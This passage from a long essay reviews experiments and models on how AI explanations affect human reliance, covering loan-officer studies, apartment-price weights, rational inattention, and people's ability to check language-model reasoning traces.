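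People in the high-stakes group therefore had a much stronger reason to question the AI. They spent longer on each diagnosis, as the effort account predicts, but accepted more of the AI's mistakes. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to stick to a correct first answer when the AI disagreed, while in the high-stakes group extra time made almost no difference. The estimates show only that the benefit of extra time disappeared, although Johnson describes this as people deferring more to the AI the longer they deliberated.

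Participants may have been willing to make an effort but had no good way to check a difficult X-ray, since the experiment included no explanations. That would account for the wasted time, but not for the additional mistakes. Johnson suggests that people under pressure may let the AI take responsibility for a decision they feel unsure about. The two groups had only 24 and 28 people, so the result needs to be repeated before it is strong evidence against the effort account.

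### Explanations people prefer not to see

People can also skip an explanation because they suspect they won't like what is in it. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as loan officers and decide on real $10,000 loans from a private lender in the United States. There were 2,512 participants, according to Rand (2026) in *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough*. They considered borrowers in pairs, where the AI predicted a chance of default below 10% for one borrower and above 90% for the other. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and approve both loans. Many could also choose whether to see an explanation of the prediction.

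About 80% of participants chose to see the risk predictions, but only about 45% chose to see the explanations, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. Effort could account for that difference, because an explanation takes longer to read than a risk score. The effect of pay is harder to attribute to effort. Some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others received $1.00 only if the loan was repaid. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI* reports that the second group avoided explanations at a rate 8.8 percentage points higher, although they were more likely to ask for the predictions.

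With one borrower below 10% and the other above 90%, anyone paid for repayment would fund the safer one whatever the reasons were, so a defender of the effort account could argue that the explanation was worthless to them. But Chan also tested versions in which the explanation couldn't raise the subject of discrimination. *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, Chan's (2025) registered plan, describes replacing the borrowers' race and gender with whether their phone numbers were odd or even. Without the demographic details, the difference between the two pay groups almost vanished. An explanation involving phone numbers takes about as much effort to read as one involving race, so effort can't explain why the subject mattered.

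Chan attributes skipping explanations to wilful ignorance. Participants who learn that the AI penalised a borrower for being Black or female have to choose between a bonus and a clear conscience. Those who never look can take the bonus and assume that the prediction was fair. When explanations revealed a penalty for race or gender, participants who saw them were 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards treating the two borrowers equally. When other participants could reduce the decision-makers' bonuses, they deducted more from those who had chosen not to know.

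Altiorem also describes the 8.8-point increase as a rise of 19.5%, which implies that about 45% of people on a fixed bonus, who had no money at stake in the repayment, avoided the explanation. Most of them may have skipped it because it took effort, didn't interest them or, they believed, wouldn't change anything. The finding therefore doesn't show that most skipping is wilful ignorance.

The difference in motive matters to a bank. An officer who skips explanations because they take too long might read shorter ones. An officer who suspects that the system disadvantages women, and whose bonus depends on repayment, may avoid a short explanation more eagerly than a long one, because a single clear sentence is harder to misunderstand. Chan describes people who use AI as "strategic, motivated, and sometimes willfully ignorant". The word "strategic" also fits people who skip explanations to save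 effort, but here people are avoiding an uncomfortable choice rather than the work of reading.

### Explanations people undervalue

Chan's second experiment removed the moral conflict and found another reason people skip explanations. Participants predicted whether a past borrower had repaid a loan. The AI called the loan high-risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay for an explanation of whether the employment gap was the reason.

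They then learned, free of charge, that the borrower had spent those two years earning a full-time professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, because it would show whether the AI had marked the borrower down for the gap. If so, the AI had probably misread a good sign as a bad one, and participants could discount its warning. If the AI had some other reason for the warning, the certificate gave them no reason to discount it.

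People nevertheless offered 25.6% less for the explanation after they learned about the certificate. They seem to have felt they already knew enough, and didn't think through what they would do with each possible answer. When Chan guided people through that reasoning, their offers rose by 23.7%.

According to the effort account, people weigh the effort of reading an explanation against the benefit they expect, and they can misjudge that benefit. Here they underestimated it, which leads to less reading. A loan officer who has phoned the van buyer and learned that the missed payments were a clerical error could make the same mistake. The call seems to settle the matter, but the error gives the officer a strong reason to check how heavily the system weighted those payments. Making the chart easier to read wouldn't help an officer who sees no reason to open it.

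### Telling the two accounts apart

The effort account is hard to test after the fact because it can explain a failed explanation in more than one way. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that Gagan Bansal and colleagues found no reduction in overreliance because one of their tasks was too easy to need an explanation and another came with explanations that were too complicated. Both suggestions are plausible, but if every failure can be attributed to either an easy task or a hard explanation, no failure can count against the account. To test it, researchers would have to measure the effort of doing the task and the effort of understanding the explanation before they knew the result.

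The bias account can also be adjusted to fit contrary evidence. If people check more carefully when they can earn a bonus, its defenders can say that the money prompted slow thinking to override the habit. With that adjustment, the account predicts nearly everything the effort account does.

Some studies ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. This popular test doesn't show whether people agree with the AI because of anchoring or to save effort. Spillner and colleagues cite a study in which people who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI. Both explanations fit that result, because the AI's answer could no longer influence people's first judgement, and they had also finished most of the work before seeing it, so rejecting it took little extra effort.

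A better experiment would start by timing a separate group of people as they checked the same cases with and without the explanation. The researchers would use those times and the pay to predict which explanations were worth reading. In the main experiment, participants would have to click a button to see the explanation, and the researchers would record who opened it and for how long. If people opened explanations when the predicted benefit exceeded the effort and ignored them otherwise, that would be strong evidence for the effort account. If opening rates barely changed when pay rose fiftyfold or reading time fell by half, that would count against it.

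The clearest evidence of a bias would come from people who have already done the reading. Suppose everyone studies the same file and an explanation that exposes the AI's mistake, then answers questions to show they understood both. Half see the AI's prediction before this material and half see it afterwards, and everyone is paid well for a right answer. By the time they decide, accepting the prediction saves them no effort. If those who saw the prediction first still accept it more often than the others when it is wrong, effort can't be the reason.

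## How a costly explanation can make decisions worse

An explanation that people skip doesn't make their decisions worse, though it may be useless. Researchers have proposed several ways in which an explanation that people read, or at least glance at, could lead to worse decisions. Some have little to do with the effort of reading, and in a few the explanation does harm by making the decision feel too easy.

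### Persuasion without checking

An explanation may persuade people who have barely looked at it. For *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. They picked examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people (84% on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions). Earlier experiments had mostly used an AI that was much more accurate than its users, so anything that made people follow it would have looked like an improvement.

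Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short written argument for an answer to the logic question. On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time overall without an explanation and 88% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But on both the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

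The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than people who saw only the AI's confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on book reviews, so participants learned to rely on it less.

The highlights may have made people's decisions about the beer reviews worse by saving them effort. If a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, a reader who sees the praise highlighted may stop there. In a pilot study, people were less inclined to accept wrong answers when the display also highlighted words that supported the opposite answer. The effort of reading the highlights can't explain the harm, because they were in the text itself and a whole review took about 17 seconds to judge.

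An explanation with no content helps isolate the effect of persuasion. In the reanalysis of fake hotel reviews described earlier, highlighting random words produced most of the improvement that real highlights did, even though random words can't help anyone check an answer. In two hotel-review experiments that Bansal and colleagues tabulate, the AI was right about 87% of the time and unaided people were right 51% to 55% of the time. With a gap that large, people become more accurate by following the AI more often, so persuasion could account for the benefit of the random highlights. The same persuasion would do harm if the AI were less accurate than its users.

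However, including an explanation doesn't always make people more likely to accept a prediction. The written maze routes, which were tedious to follow, led to about as much overreliance as giving no explanation.

A later experiment with medical students found the same pattern as with the beer reviews. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues asked 257 students at a Chinese teaching hospital to diagnose 15 real cases each. The students estimated the probability of a diagnosis, saw advice from the language model GPT-4, and then estimated again. Some students also saw the reasons for the advice, which was right 73.4% of the time. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong.

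"Paradox" is a strong word for this result, because the explanations helped on average. Weighting the two effects by how often the advice was right gives:

0.734 × 4.3 − 0.266 × 4.6 ≈ 1.9 percentage points

The paper reports a net benefit of 3.2 points, but that figure excludes the loss from wrong advice. With effects of this size, explanations would lower overall accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 52% of the time.

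The paper also describes students who were very unsure of the diagnosis beforehand as the most vulnerable. They lost 14.4 points from explanations of wrong advice but gained 13.8 from explanations of right advice. If they received right advice as often as everyone else, they gained about 6 points overall, more than the average student. But an average gain can still hide serious harm if a wrong diagnosis hurts one patient more than a right one helps another.

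The 2026 news report *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* (Okoone) describes a study in which 228 experienced evaluators assessed nearly 50 entries to an innovation challenge at MIT. They worked without AI, with a language model's recommendation to pass or reject, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. A second report, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), says that the explained recommendations may have led to worse decisions than the unexplained ones. "Worse" means further from the judgement of four human experts, since nobody yet knew which entries would succeed.

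### Detail that hides a mistake

A second danger is that a reader occupied with the explanation misses an obvious mistake. The main evidence comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 participants in all. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model that multiplied facts about each apartment by fixed weights and added up the results.

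Every participant saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The researchers varied whether the model used two of the facts or all eight, and whether people could see the weights. They chose apartments for which the two-fact and eight-fact models almost always predicted the same price. Any difference in people's estimates therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. This worked well enough for ordinary apartments but gave far too high a price for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Everyone who had the model's help overestimated its price compared with people who had no model. But those who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its prediction than those who saw only the prediction. The result held in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices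 scaled to a tenth.

People who saw the $350,000 weight were less likely to notice the model's mistake. The researchers suspect that the numbers overwhelmed them, so they overlooked the odd combination of rooms. The other two experiments support this. In one, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those who later saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than people had in the earlier experiments. In the other, some people saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual. Seeing the weights did almost no harm to this group, so people evidently could recognise the problem once they looked at it.

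Effort plausibly contributed to this result, because working through the weights took attention that participants could have given to the apartment. But the design of the experiments made the weights unusually hard to ignore. In the first two experiments, participants had to guess the model's prediction before they saw it, so anyone who could see the weights had a reason to do the arithmetic. Participants also received a flat $2.50 regardless of accuracy, so they had no financial reason to look for mistakes. A loan officer who can ignore the weights and is held responsible for bad loans might do better.

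The evidence for the overload explanation is also incomplete, because the comparison that shows the harm combines people who saw two weights with people who saw eight. It doesn't show that more detail did more harm, and two weights are not much to take in. The effect may also occur only in very unusual cases. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the weights made no clear difference to how far people departed from the model's predicted price.

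By contrast, more recent research by Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, found that explanations improved people's performance. They argue that people have difficulty validating a prediction when they can't see how the AI arrived at it. The apartment experiments are best read as a warning about lists of weights, which show how the model reached its price but don't highlight the fact that makes the price absurd.

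### Effort with nothing to show for it

The simplest harm is wasted time. If an officer spends four minutes on the explanation in each of thirty files and changes no decisions, the bank has paid for two hours of work and gained nothing. An officer who is tired after twenty explanations may also judge the last ten files badly.

There is little evidence that explanations make decisions worse by demanding more mental effort, partly because, as Cau and Spano note, studies of decisions made with AI rarely measure cognitive load. *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI* (Margondai and Mouloua, 2026) proposes that explanations can deplete people's autonomy by adding to that load, but it presents a theoretical framework and no experiment.

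*Engaging with AI* (2025) comes closer to testing this. The study compared six kinds of support for high-stakes decisions, including written explanations, visual explanations and questions from the AI, and estimated the information load of each. The AI's confidence level had a low load and let people judge a suggestion at a glance. The researchers conclude that demanding forms of support "may hinder performance" when people get no help interpreting them. However, a confidence level and a written explanation also provide different information, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of effort.

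This kind of waste lasts only if something keeps people reading, such as a bank rule or a mistaken belief that it helps.

### A model of effort and reliance

A mathematical model shows when an explanation could make people work harder even if they choose their effort sensibly. The model uses rational inattention, an idea from economics. Mackowiak, Matejka and Wiederholt explain in *Rational Inattention* that the idea starts from the premise that people can't process all the information available to them but can choose what to attend to. In this version, a person chooses how much to find out, and finding out more takes more effort.

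*Beyond the Black Box*, a paper by Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt in *Management Science*, applies this idea to AI explanations. A person has to choose between two answers, such as two maze exits, and an AI recommends one. The AI is either good, meaning always right, or poor, meaning right half the time. The person knows how likely the AI is to be good but not whether it is.

A reassuring explanation suggests that the AI is good, and a worrying one suggests that it is poor. The researchers define the level of explainability as the chance that this suggestion is correct. It ranges from 50%, which is no better than having no explanation, to 100%.

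After seeing the prediction and the explanation, the person can accept the answer or investigate further. The cost of investigating is:

effort cost = λ × (uncertainty before − uncertainty after)

Uncertainty here is entropy, which is highest when the two answers seem equally likely and zero when the person is sure. The constant λ is how heavily the mental effort of removing each unit of uncertainty weighs against the value of a right answer. λ is higher when the task is complex, the person is pressed for time or the stakes are low.

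The best strategy turns out to be simple. The person investigates until they reach a certain level of confidence, then stops. Anyone who is already more confident than that after reading the explanation accepts the answer without investigating. The stopping point is:

e^(1/λ) / (1 + e^(1/λ))

If λ is 0.46, the person stops at about 90% confidence. If λ is 0.58, they settle for about 85%.

Suppose the AI has a 60% chance of being good, which makes it right 80% of the time overall, and the two answers are equally likely beforehand. For a hurried person who settles for 85% confidence, the model's formulas give the following results.

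| Explanation | Predictions investigated | Right decisions | Wrong predictions accepted, per 100 | Right predictions rejected, per 100 | Effort (no explanation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 85% | 13.9 | 1.1 | 100 |
| Weak (correct clue 60% of the time) | 100% | 85% | 13.9 | 1.1 | 91 |
| Strong (correct clue 90% of the time) | 42% | 91.7% | 5.8 | 2.5 | 141 |

Without an explanation, the person is 80% confident in every prediction and investigates each one a little to reach 85%. A weak explanation raises their initial confidence to just under 85% if it is reassuring, or lowers it to 75% if it is worrying. Either way, the person still investigates and stops at 85%, so accuracy stays the same. But the explanation supplies some of the information they would have looked for, which reduces the total effort by 9%.

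A strong explanation changes what the person does. If it is reassuring, their confidence rises to about 97% and they accept the prediction at once. If it is worrying, their confidence falls to 57%, close to chance, and they have to investigate thoroughly to get back to 85%.

Overreliance falls because the person accepts predictions unchecked only when there is good evidence for them, and examines the rest carefully. Underreliance rises because a poor AI is still right half the time. When an explanation raises doubts, a person who began with near-even odds that the AI was right will sometimes investigate a correct prediction and reject it. Reassuring explanations prevent some of these rejections, but the number of rejections can't fall below zero, so they don't fully offset the increase.

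The same reasoning applies to effort. A reassuring explanation saves the hurried person very little work, because they would only have investigated until their confidence rose from 80% to 85%. A worrying explanation creates much more work for them. Overall, the strong explanation increases their effort by 41%. Someone with more time, who would have investigated until they were 90% confident, saves more when the explanation is reassuring, so the same explanation reduces their total effort by 14%.

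So the people least able to take on extra work are the most likely to get it. A complex task has the same effect as a shortage of time, since both raise λ. Doubt about the AI adds to the problem, because a less trustworthy AI produces worrying explanations more often.

The researchers derived these results by proof from a model, not by observing people. The model assumes that people weigh evidence perfectly and know how often the AI is good. It also covers only one decision at a time, so it can't show how tiredness from one file affects the next.

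Boyacı and colleagues prove that accuracy minus the burden of mental effort always rises as the explanation becomes more informative, so their model doesn't show that explanations leave readers worse off. The hurried person works 41% harder because the extra accuracy is worth the effort to them.

The bank could still lose money overall. Suppose the figures in the table applied to 100 recommended rejections, and turning away a good customer costs $2,000 while a bad loan costs $12,000, as in the earlier example. With the strong explanation, the bank would save about $16,000 by keeping good customers but lose about $17,000 on bad loans. The bank loses because the officer in this example treats the two mistakes as equally serious. An officer who shared the bank's priorities would be slower to overturn a rejection.

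The basic model also assumes that reading the explanation takes no effort. When the researchers add effort to the model, people ignore the explanation once reading it takes too much, and they decide as they would without it. If learning something from the explanation takes as much effort as finding it out directly, the explanation is never worth reading. This fits the maze experiments, and Boyacı and colleagues use written routes as their own example of an explanation that takes effort to read. In this model, an explanation that takes too much effort is useless but not harmful, as long as people can skip it and judge its value correctly.

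Predictions can increase effort even without explanations. *Human and machine* (2020), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, models this case. In its model, machine predictions always improve overall accuracy, but they can make some kinds of error more common. They can also lead people who are pressed for time or doing several things at once to work harder.

### Rejecting right answers

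The apartment experiments provide some evidence that complex explanations lead people to reject good predictions. On the ten ordinary apartments, people who saw all eight weights departed further from the model's prices than the other groups did, and their own estimates were less accurate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found this in their first two experiments, though they hadn't planned the comparison. On average, participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's prices.

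The people who saw eight weights also had the most trouble guessing what the model would predict. They may have lost confidence in a calculation they couldn't follow, or made mistakes in the arithmetic and trusted their own result. In either case, effort would be part of the cause. But the experiment doesn't show which happened, or whether people would have trusted an equally complex explanation with the sums already done.

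This evidence conflicts with the findings on persuasion. On the beer reviews, the logic questions and the medical cases, explanations led people to reject fewer of the AI's right answers. The type of answer may matter, because people can adjust a price they half believe by $100,000 but have to either accept or reject a diagnosis or the verdict on a review. Underreliance is possible, but there is much more evidence of overreliance.

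### A false sense of understanding

People can also stop reading too early because they think they understand. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) found that users of tools for interpreting AI models settled for a "good enough" understanding. Interactive features meant to make people think more carefully didn't help.

Effort contributes to worse decisions because people settle for partial understanding when full understanding takes too much work. This is often sensible, but it becomes harmful when readers treat what they have understood as sufficient grounds for accepting a prediction. For example, a loan officer might correctly learn from a chart that missed payments count heavily against an applicant, and feel able to judge a rejection, without noticing that the chart doesn't show whether the applicant really missed them.

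Even understanding a model may not help people use it well. In the apartment experiments, people who saw the two-weight model were the best at predicting its prices, so they had learned how it worked. But they were no better at following it when it was right, and seeing the weights made people worse at correcting its most obvious mistake. It is less clear whether the weights also gave people false confidence. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-weight model were more confident in its predictions than people who saw only the output of the eight-weight model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the second experiment, there was no reliable difference.

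The medical students' estimates are better evidence of misplaced confidence. Khanna and colleagues used how far the students changed their minds to infer how accurate they believed the AI was. When the AI explained its advice, the students treated it as 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong, although its true accuracy was 73.4%. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they trusted both too much. They also underestimated by 23% how much the explained advice would influence them.

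Two experiments with professionals, reported in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, suggest the opposite. The paper is about people's confidence in their own ability, not in the AI. Researchers asked 149 German real estate agents to predict apartment prices and 200 finance and insurance professionals to predict whether borrowers would repay loans. For each case, participants could make the prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. In half the conditions, participants first saw charts showing how the AI generally used each piece of information.

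People who saw the charts became better at judging their own ability and delegated more often and more effectively. The benefit came mainly when the AI's reasoning differed from theirs, which made them less overconfident. For example, a loan officer might learn that the system gives great weight to whether an applicant is a new client, and start to doubt their own judgement of new clients.

This result is good evidence that an explanation can make people more realistic about themselves, but it doesn't settle whether explanations give people false confidence in a particular prediction. Participants didn't see the AI's predictions until the end, so a convincing explanation couldn't lead them to accept a wrong prediction. They also studied one explanation before the task rather than a new one with each case. The explanation didn't measurably improve their understanding of the AI, so its benefit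 came from what they learned about their own limits.

### Why hiding the reasons might help

If explanations can mislead people, it may sometimes be better not to give any. Li, Li and colleagues make a theoretical case for this in *Attribution and Persuasion*. They call an AI interpretable if a person can see its recommendation and the information behind it, and uninterpretable if the person sees only the recommendation.

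Suppose the officer wants to approve the van loan and the system recommends rejection. The system may have used information the officer overlooked, such as a second missed payment, which Li and colleagues call an attention difference. Or both may have taken the fourteen months of self-employment into account but weighed it differently, which is a comprehension difference. People defer to the system more readily over an attention difference, because admitting an oversight is easier than accepting that the system has better judgement.

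An interpretable system shows the loan officer why it disagrees. If it relied only on the applicant's self-employment, which the officer has already considered, the officer will probably approve the loan anyway. If the system gives no reasons, the officer has to allow for the possibility that there was a missed payment, and that can be enough to change the officer's mind even when the system relied only on self-employment. Hiding the reasons therefore makes the system more persuasive, which helps only when its recommendation is right.

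The argument becomes stronger when officers care about their reputations. Skilled officers trust their own judgement and often overrule the system, so following it can make an officer look unskilled. Less skilled officers then overrule it too, even when it is right, to look skilled. If the system gives no reasons, skilled officers have more cause to follow it, and others can do the same without embarrassment, which can improve decisions.

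Hiding the reasons can also make people work harder. An officer who sees what the recommendation was based on can judge whether it is sensible without going back to the file, and may rely on the system instead of investigating. Without that information, the officer can settle the disagreement only by rereading the file, phoning the applicant or asking a colleague. Li and colleagues show that this extra investigation sometimes leads to better decisions than the explanation would have, so in these cases the explanation does harm by saving the officer effort.

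These conclusions assume that officers reason perfectly about why the system might disagree with them. The previous section described many people who accepted an AI's answer without investigating, and a system that gives no reasons might lead more people to do so. The main version of the model also assumes that neither the person nor the AI sees a warning sign that isn't there. This rules out the clerical error in the van loan, where the system counts missed payments that never happened. The researchers report that their results hold when they relax this assumption. But an officer who knows about the error from a phone call can discount the recommendation only if the system reveals that it relied on those payments.

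## Long explanations from language models

A language model can write a page of reasons for rejecting the van loan in a few seconds, and another page for approving it. Earlier explanations had natural limits, since a chart needed only one bar per feature and somebody had to design it. Generated text has no such limit, so an explanation can easily take longer to read than to produce. The text is also fluent whether or not it is true, so a paragraph about a missed payment that never happened reads as smoothly as a paragraph about a real one.

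### Traces, summaries and rationales

The loan officer might see a reasoning trace, a summary of it, or a rationale that the model wrote after making its recommendation. The model writes the trace before the recommendation, and the trace helps to produce it because everything a model has already written affects what it writes next. But most of the model's computation never appears as text, so a trace can omit something that decided the outcome.

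A summary is a shorter version of the trace, often written by a second model. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries instead of raw traces. A summary saves the officer time but may leave out the step that contained the mistake.

A model writes a rationale after the recommendation is settled, so the text only has to support it. Miller calls this justification. A rationale is often easier to read than a trace because it leaves out the false starts, but the model could write an equally clear one for a wrong recommendation.

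Readers can easily misread even a raw trace as a record of how the model worked. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested 80 people on traces for simple maths problems. The researchers deleted earlier sentences one at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. Participants then saw four of the earlier sentences and picked the one whose deletion had changed the later sentence. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

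In one example, the model is working out how far a runner sprints each week and writes, "Each sprint is 60 meters." The sentence that led to this step was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," even though an earlier sentence that gives the distance looks like the obvious source. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model started planning what to work out first.

The example also shows a limit of the test, which counts any change in a sentence's meaning, even one that would leave the calculation and the answer the same. People who can't tell what led a model to write a sentence may still be able to check its arithmetic. Checking the arithmetic is enough for an officer who wants to know whether the repayment figure is right, but not for an auditor who wants to know why the system rejected the applicant.

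### Text that helps the model but not the reader

Developers have a reason to keep reasoning traces that people struggle to read. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compared four kinds of text about questions such as which events in a passage happened at the same time: raw traces from the model DeepSeek R1, summaries of those traces, explanations another model wrote afterwards, and correct traces that a program built by picking out the relevant facts. Four groups of 25 people each read and rated five examples of one kind.

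| | Raw traces | Summaries | Later explanations | Correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I could follow each step" (higher is better) | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The paper labels these figures medians, but whole-number ratings from 25 people can't have a median of 4.65, so they are probably averages. People reported working harder on the correct traces (2.86) than on summaries (2.39) or later explanations (2.17), so the correct traces weren't the easiest in every respect.

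The researchers also trained four small language models on each kind of text. Three of the four were most accurate after training on the raw traces, which readers had rated worst. The correct traces, which readers found clearest, were among the least useful for training. A developer who chooses training text by the accuracy it produces may therefore choose text that people find hard to follow.

Bhambri and colleagues collected ratings but did not ask participants whether an answer was right. A raw trace could be exhausting to read and still expose a mistake that a pleasant summary hides.

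### Finding mistakes in written reasoning

For simple maths, reading a solution takes less time than working one out. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026), 195 people each solved three problems and graded nine written solutions, and they graded faster than they solved. Some of the solutions reached the right answer by flawed reasoning, so checking only the answer was not a reliable way to grade them. People graded 74.5% of these correctly and solved 80.8% of problems correctly, so grading was only slightly less accurate than solving.

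People did much worse when the flaw was a missing step, which they noticed only slightly more often than chance. An officer reading the trace for the van loan may spot a wrong repayment figure but not notice that the trace leaves out the applicant's savings.

Three other experiments tested whether a different format makes mistakes easier to find. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 students maths solutions either as ordinary text or in one of three interactive displays. One display highlighted the text and showed it a step at a time, another turned it into simple code, and the third drew it as a graph. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people six kinds of reasoning, including some that began with a plan or divided the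 problem into smaller ones. Schröppel tested a format in which each step repeats everything the reader needs to check it.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Ordinary step-by-step text | Other formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 125 | Find the wrong step | 66.1% | 79.3% to 85.2% |
| Lim and colleagues | 50 | Find the wrong step | 95.5% | 52.2% to 90.5% |
| Schröppel | 80 | Judge whether the answer is right | 68% | 62% (may be chance) |

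These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments changed different things. Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and changed how people moved through it. The formats that did worse in the other two experiments changed the reasoning itself, often by adding material such as a plan or repeated context. Schröppel's self-contained steps made the text about three times as long. Lim and colleagues' ordinary text was already divided into steps, so it may have had some of the advantages of a better display.

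Each experiment has weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues report that students judged 73.5% of solutions correctly with ordinary text and 85.6% with the graph. But nine of every ten solutions contained a mistake, so a student who rejected them all without reading would have scored 90%. Asking students to find the wrong step is a fairer test. Students took 64.7 seconds per solution with ordinary text and 57.9 seconds with the graph, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper gives the same test statistic for accuracy, finding the wrong step and time, so at least some of the three must be errors.

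In the experiment by Lim and colleagues, each person judged six versions of the same problem, so people who had just read a correct version may have noticed mistakes more easily. Participants preferred solutions that began with a plan, but they wrongly reported mistakes in 19.2% of the correct ones, compared with 7.7% for ordinary text. With only 50 judgments per format, that gap is a difference of only a few answers.

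Schröppel's participants also rated the self-contained steps easier to use and more useful than ordinary text. But only 13 of the 37 people given the steps recognised at least one of the AI's two mistakes, compared with 24 of the 43 given ordinary text. Schröppel suggests that the extra length may have cancelled out the benefit of clearer steps.

Participants in all three experiments read short solutions, typically with four to seven steps, but real traces can be far longer. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 97-step trace for one arithmetic puzzle. The students who read ordinary text took about 12 seconds a step, and at that speed checking the trace would take nearly 20 minutes. That estimate is probably low, because long traces also contain revisions of earlier steps. The researchers surveyed nine experienced users, some of whom complained that they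 couldn't connect a conclusion to the statements it was based on.

Chen and colleagues built ReasonDiag, a tool that looks for mistakes before the user starts reading. It checks factual claims against web sources, tests whether each conclusion follows from earlier steps, and draws lines from a suspected mistake to the steps that depend on it. In 13 traces that people had checked by hand, it found about 80% of the wrong steps, but only about 31% of its warnings were correct. The user must investigate roughly two false alarms for every real mistake it finds, which may still be quicker than reading everything.

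Sixteen people tried the tool and rated it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating mistakes. The paper concludes that the tool helps more than plain text, but nobody in the study used plain text, and the paper doesn't report how many mistakes they found. Given the results with preferred formats, a high rating is weak evidence that people will catch more mistakes.

The user could also ask another language model to check the reasoning. Sun and colleagues gave nine models flawed solutions of the same kind, including some to harder problems than people had graded. GPT-5 caught 51.6% of them, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, caught 83.4%. The models often solved the problem themselves, found that the answer matched, and then overlooked or excused the bad reasoning. A model is therefore a poor way to check whether a rejection was based on acceptable reasons, though an officer who only wants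 to know whether the answer is right may not mind.

### Longer text and greater confidence

People who can't judge an explanation's content may be swayed by its length. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 179 people to estimate the chance that a model's answers were right. Participants saw each answer with a long explanation, a short one, or only a phrase such as "I am not sure". Depending on the model, the median length was 64 to 115 words for the long explanations and 24 to 34 words for the short ones.

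Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers compared pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and calculated how often people had rated the right one as more likely to be correct. People did so 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time when they saw only the phrase. Guessing would give 50%.

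The models' internal probabilities picked out the right answer in about 75% to 78% of such pairs, so the models contained useful information about their reliability that was missing from their explanations. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the researchers kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, which makes an accurate "I am not sure" more useful for this purpose than a longer explanation.

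The experiment used older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o), and most participants knew little about the subjects. An experienced loan officer reading a current model's explanation of a loan might get more from the extra detail.

A smaller experiment suggests that very short explanations can be a problem too. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, had 24 professionals judge a model's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions. They estimated that people caught 54% of wrong answers when the text was medium-length, 25% when it was short and 31% when it was long. But the texts ranged only from 42 to 150 words, and only seven of the answers were wrong. With just two or three wrong answers at each length, one unusually easy question could have produced the advantage for medium length.

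The kind of mistake in that experiment is more informative than the length of the explanations. The researchers left the reasoning intact and changed only the conclusion, so anyone who followed the argument could see that the last line contradicted it. Some participants noticed the switch, but many others accepted the conclusion even though the reasoning was only a few sentences long.

Palod and colleagues compared traces, summaries and rationales on problems that participants would struggle to solve. They gave 125 high-school graduates questions from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgment.

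| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Rationale for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

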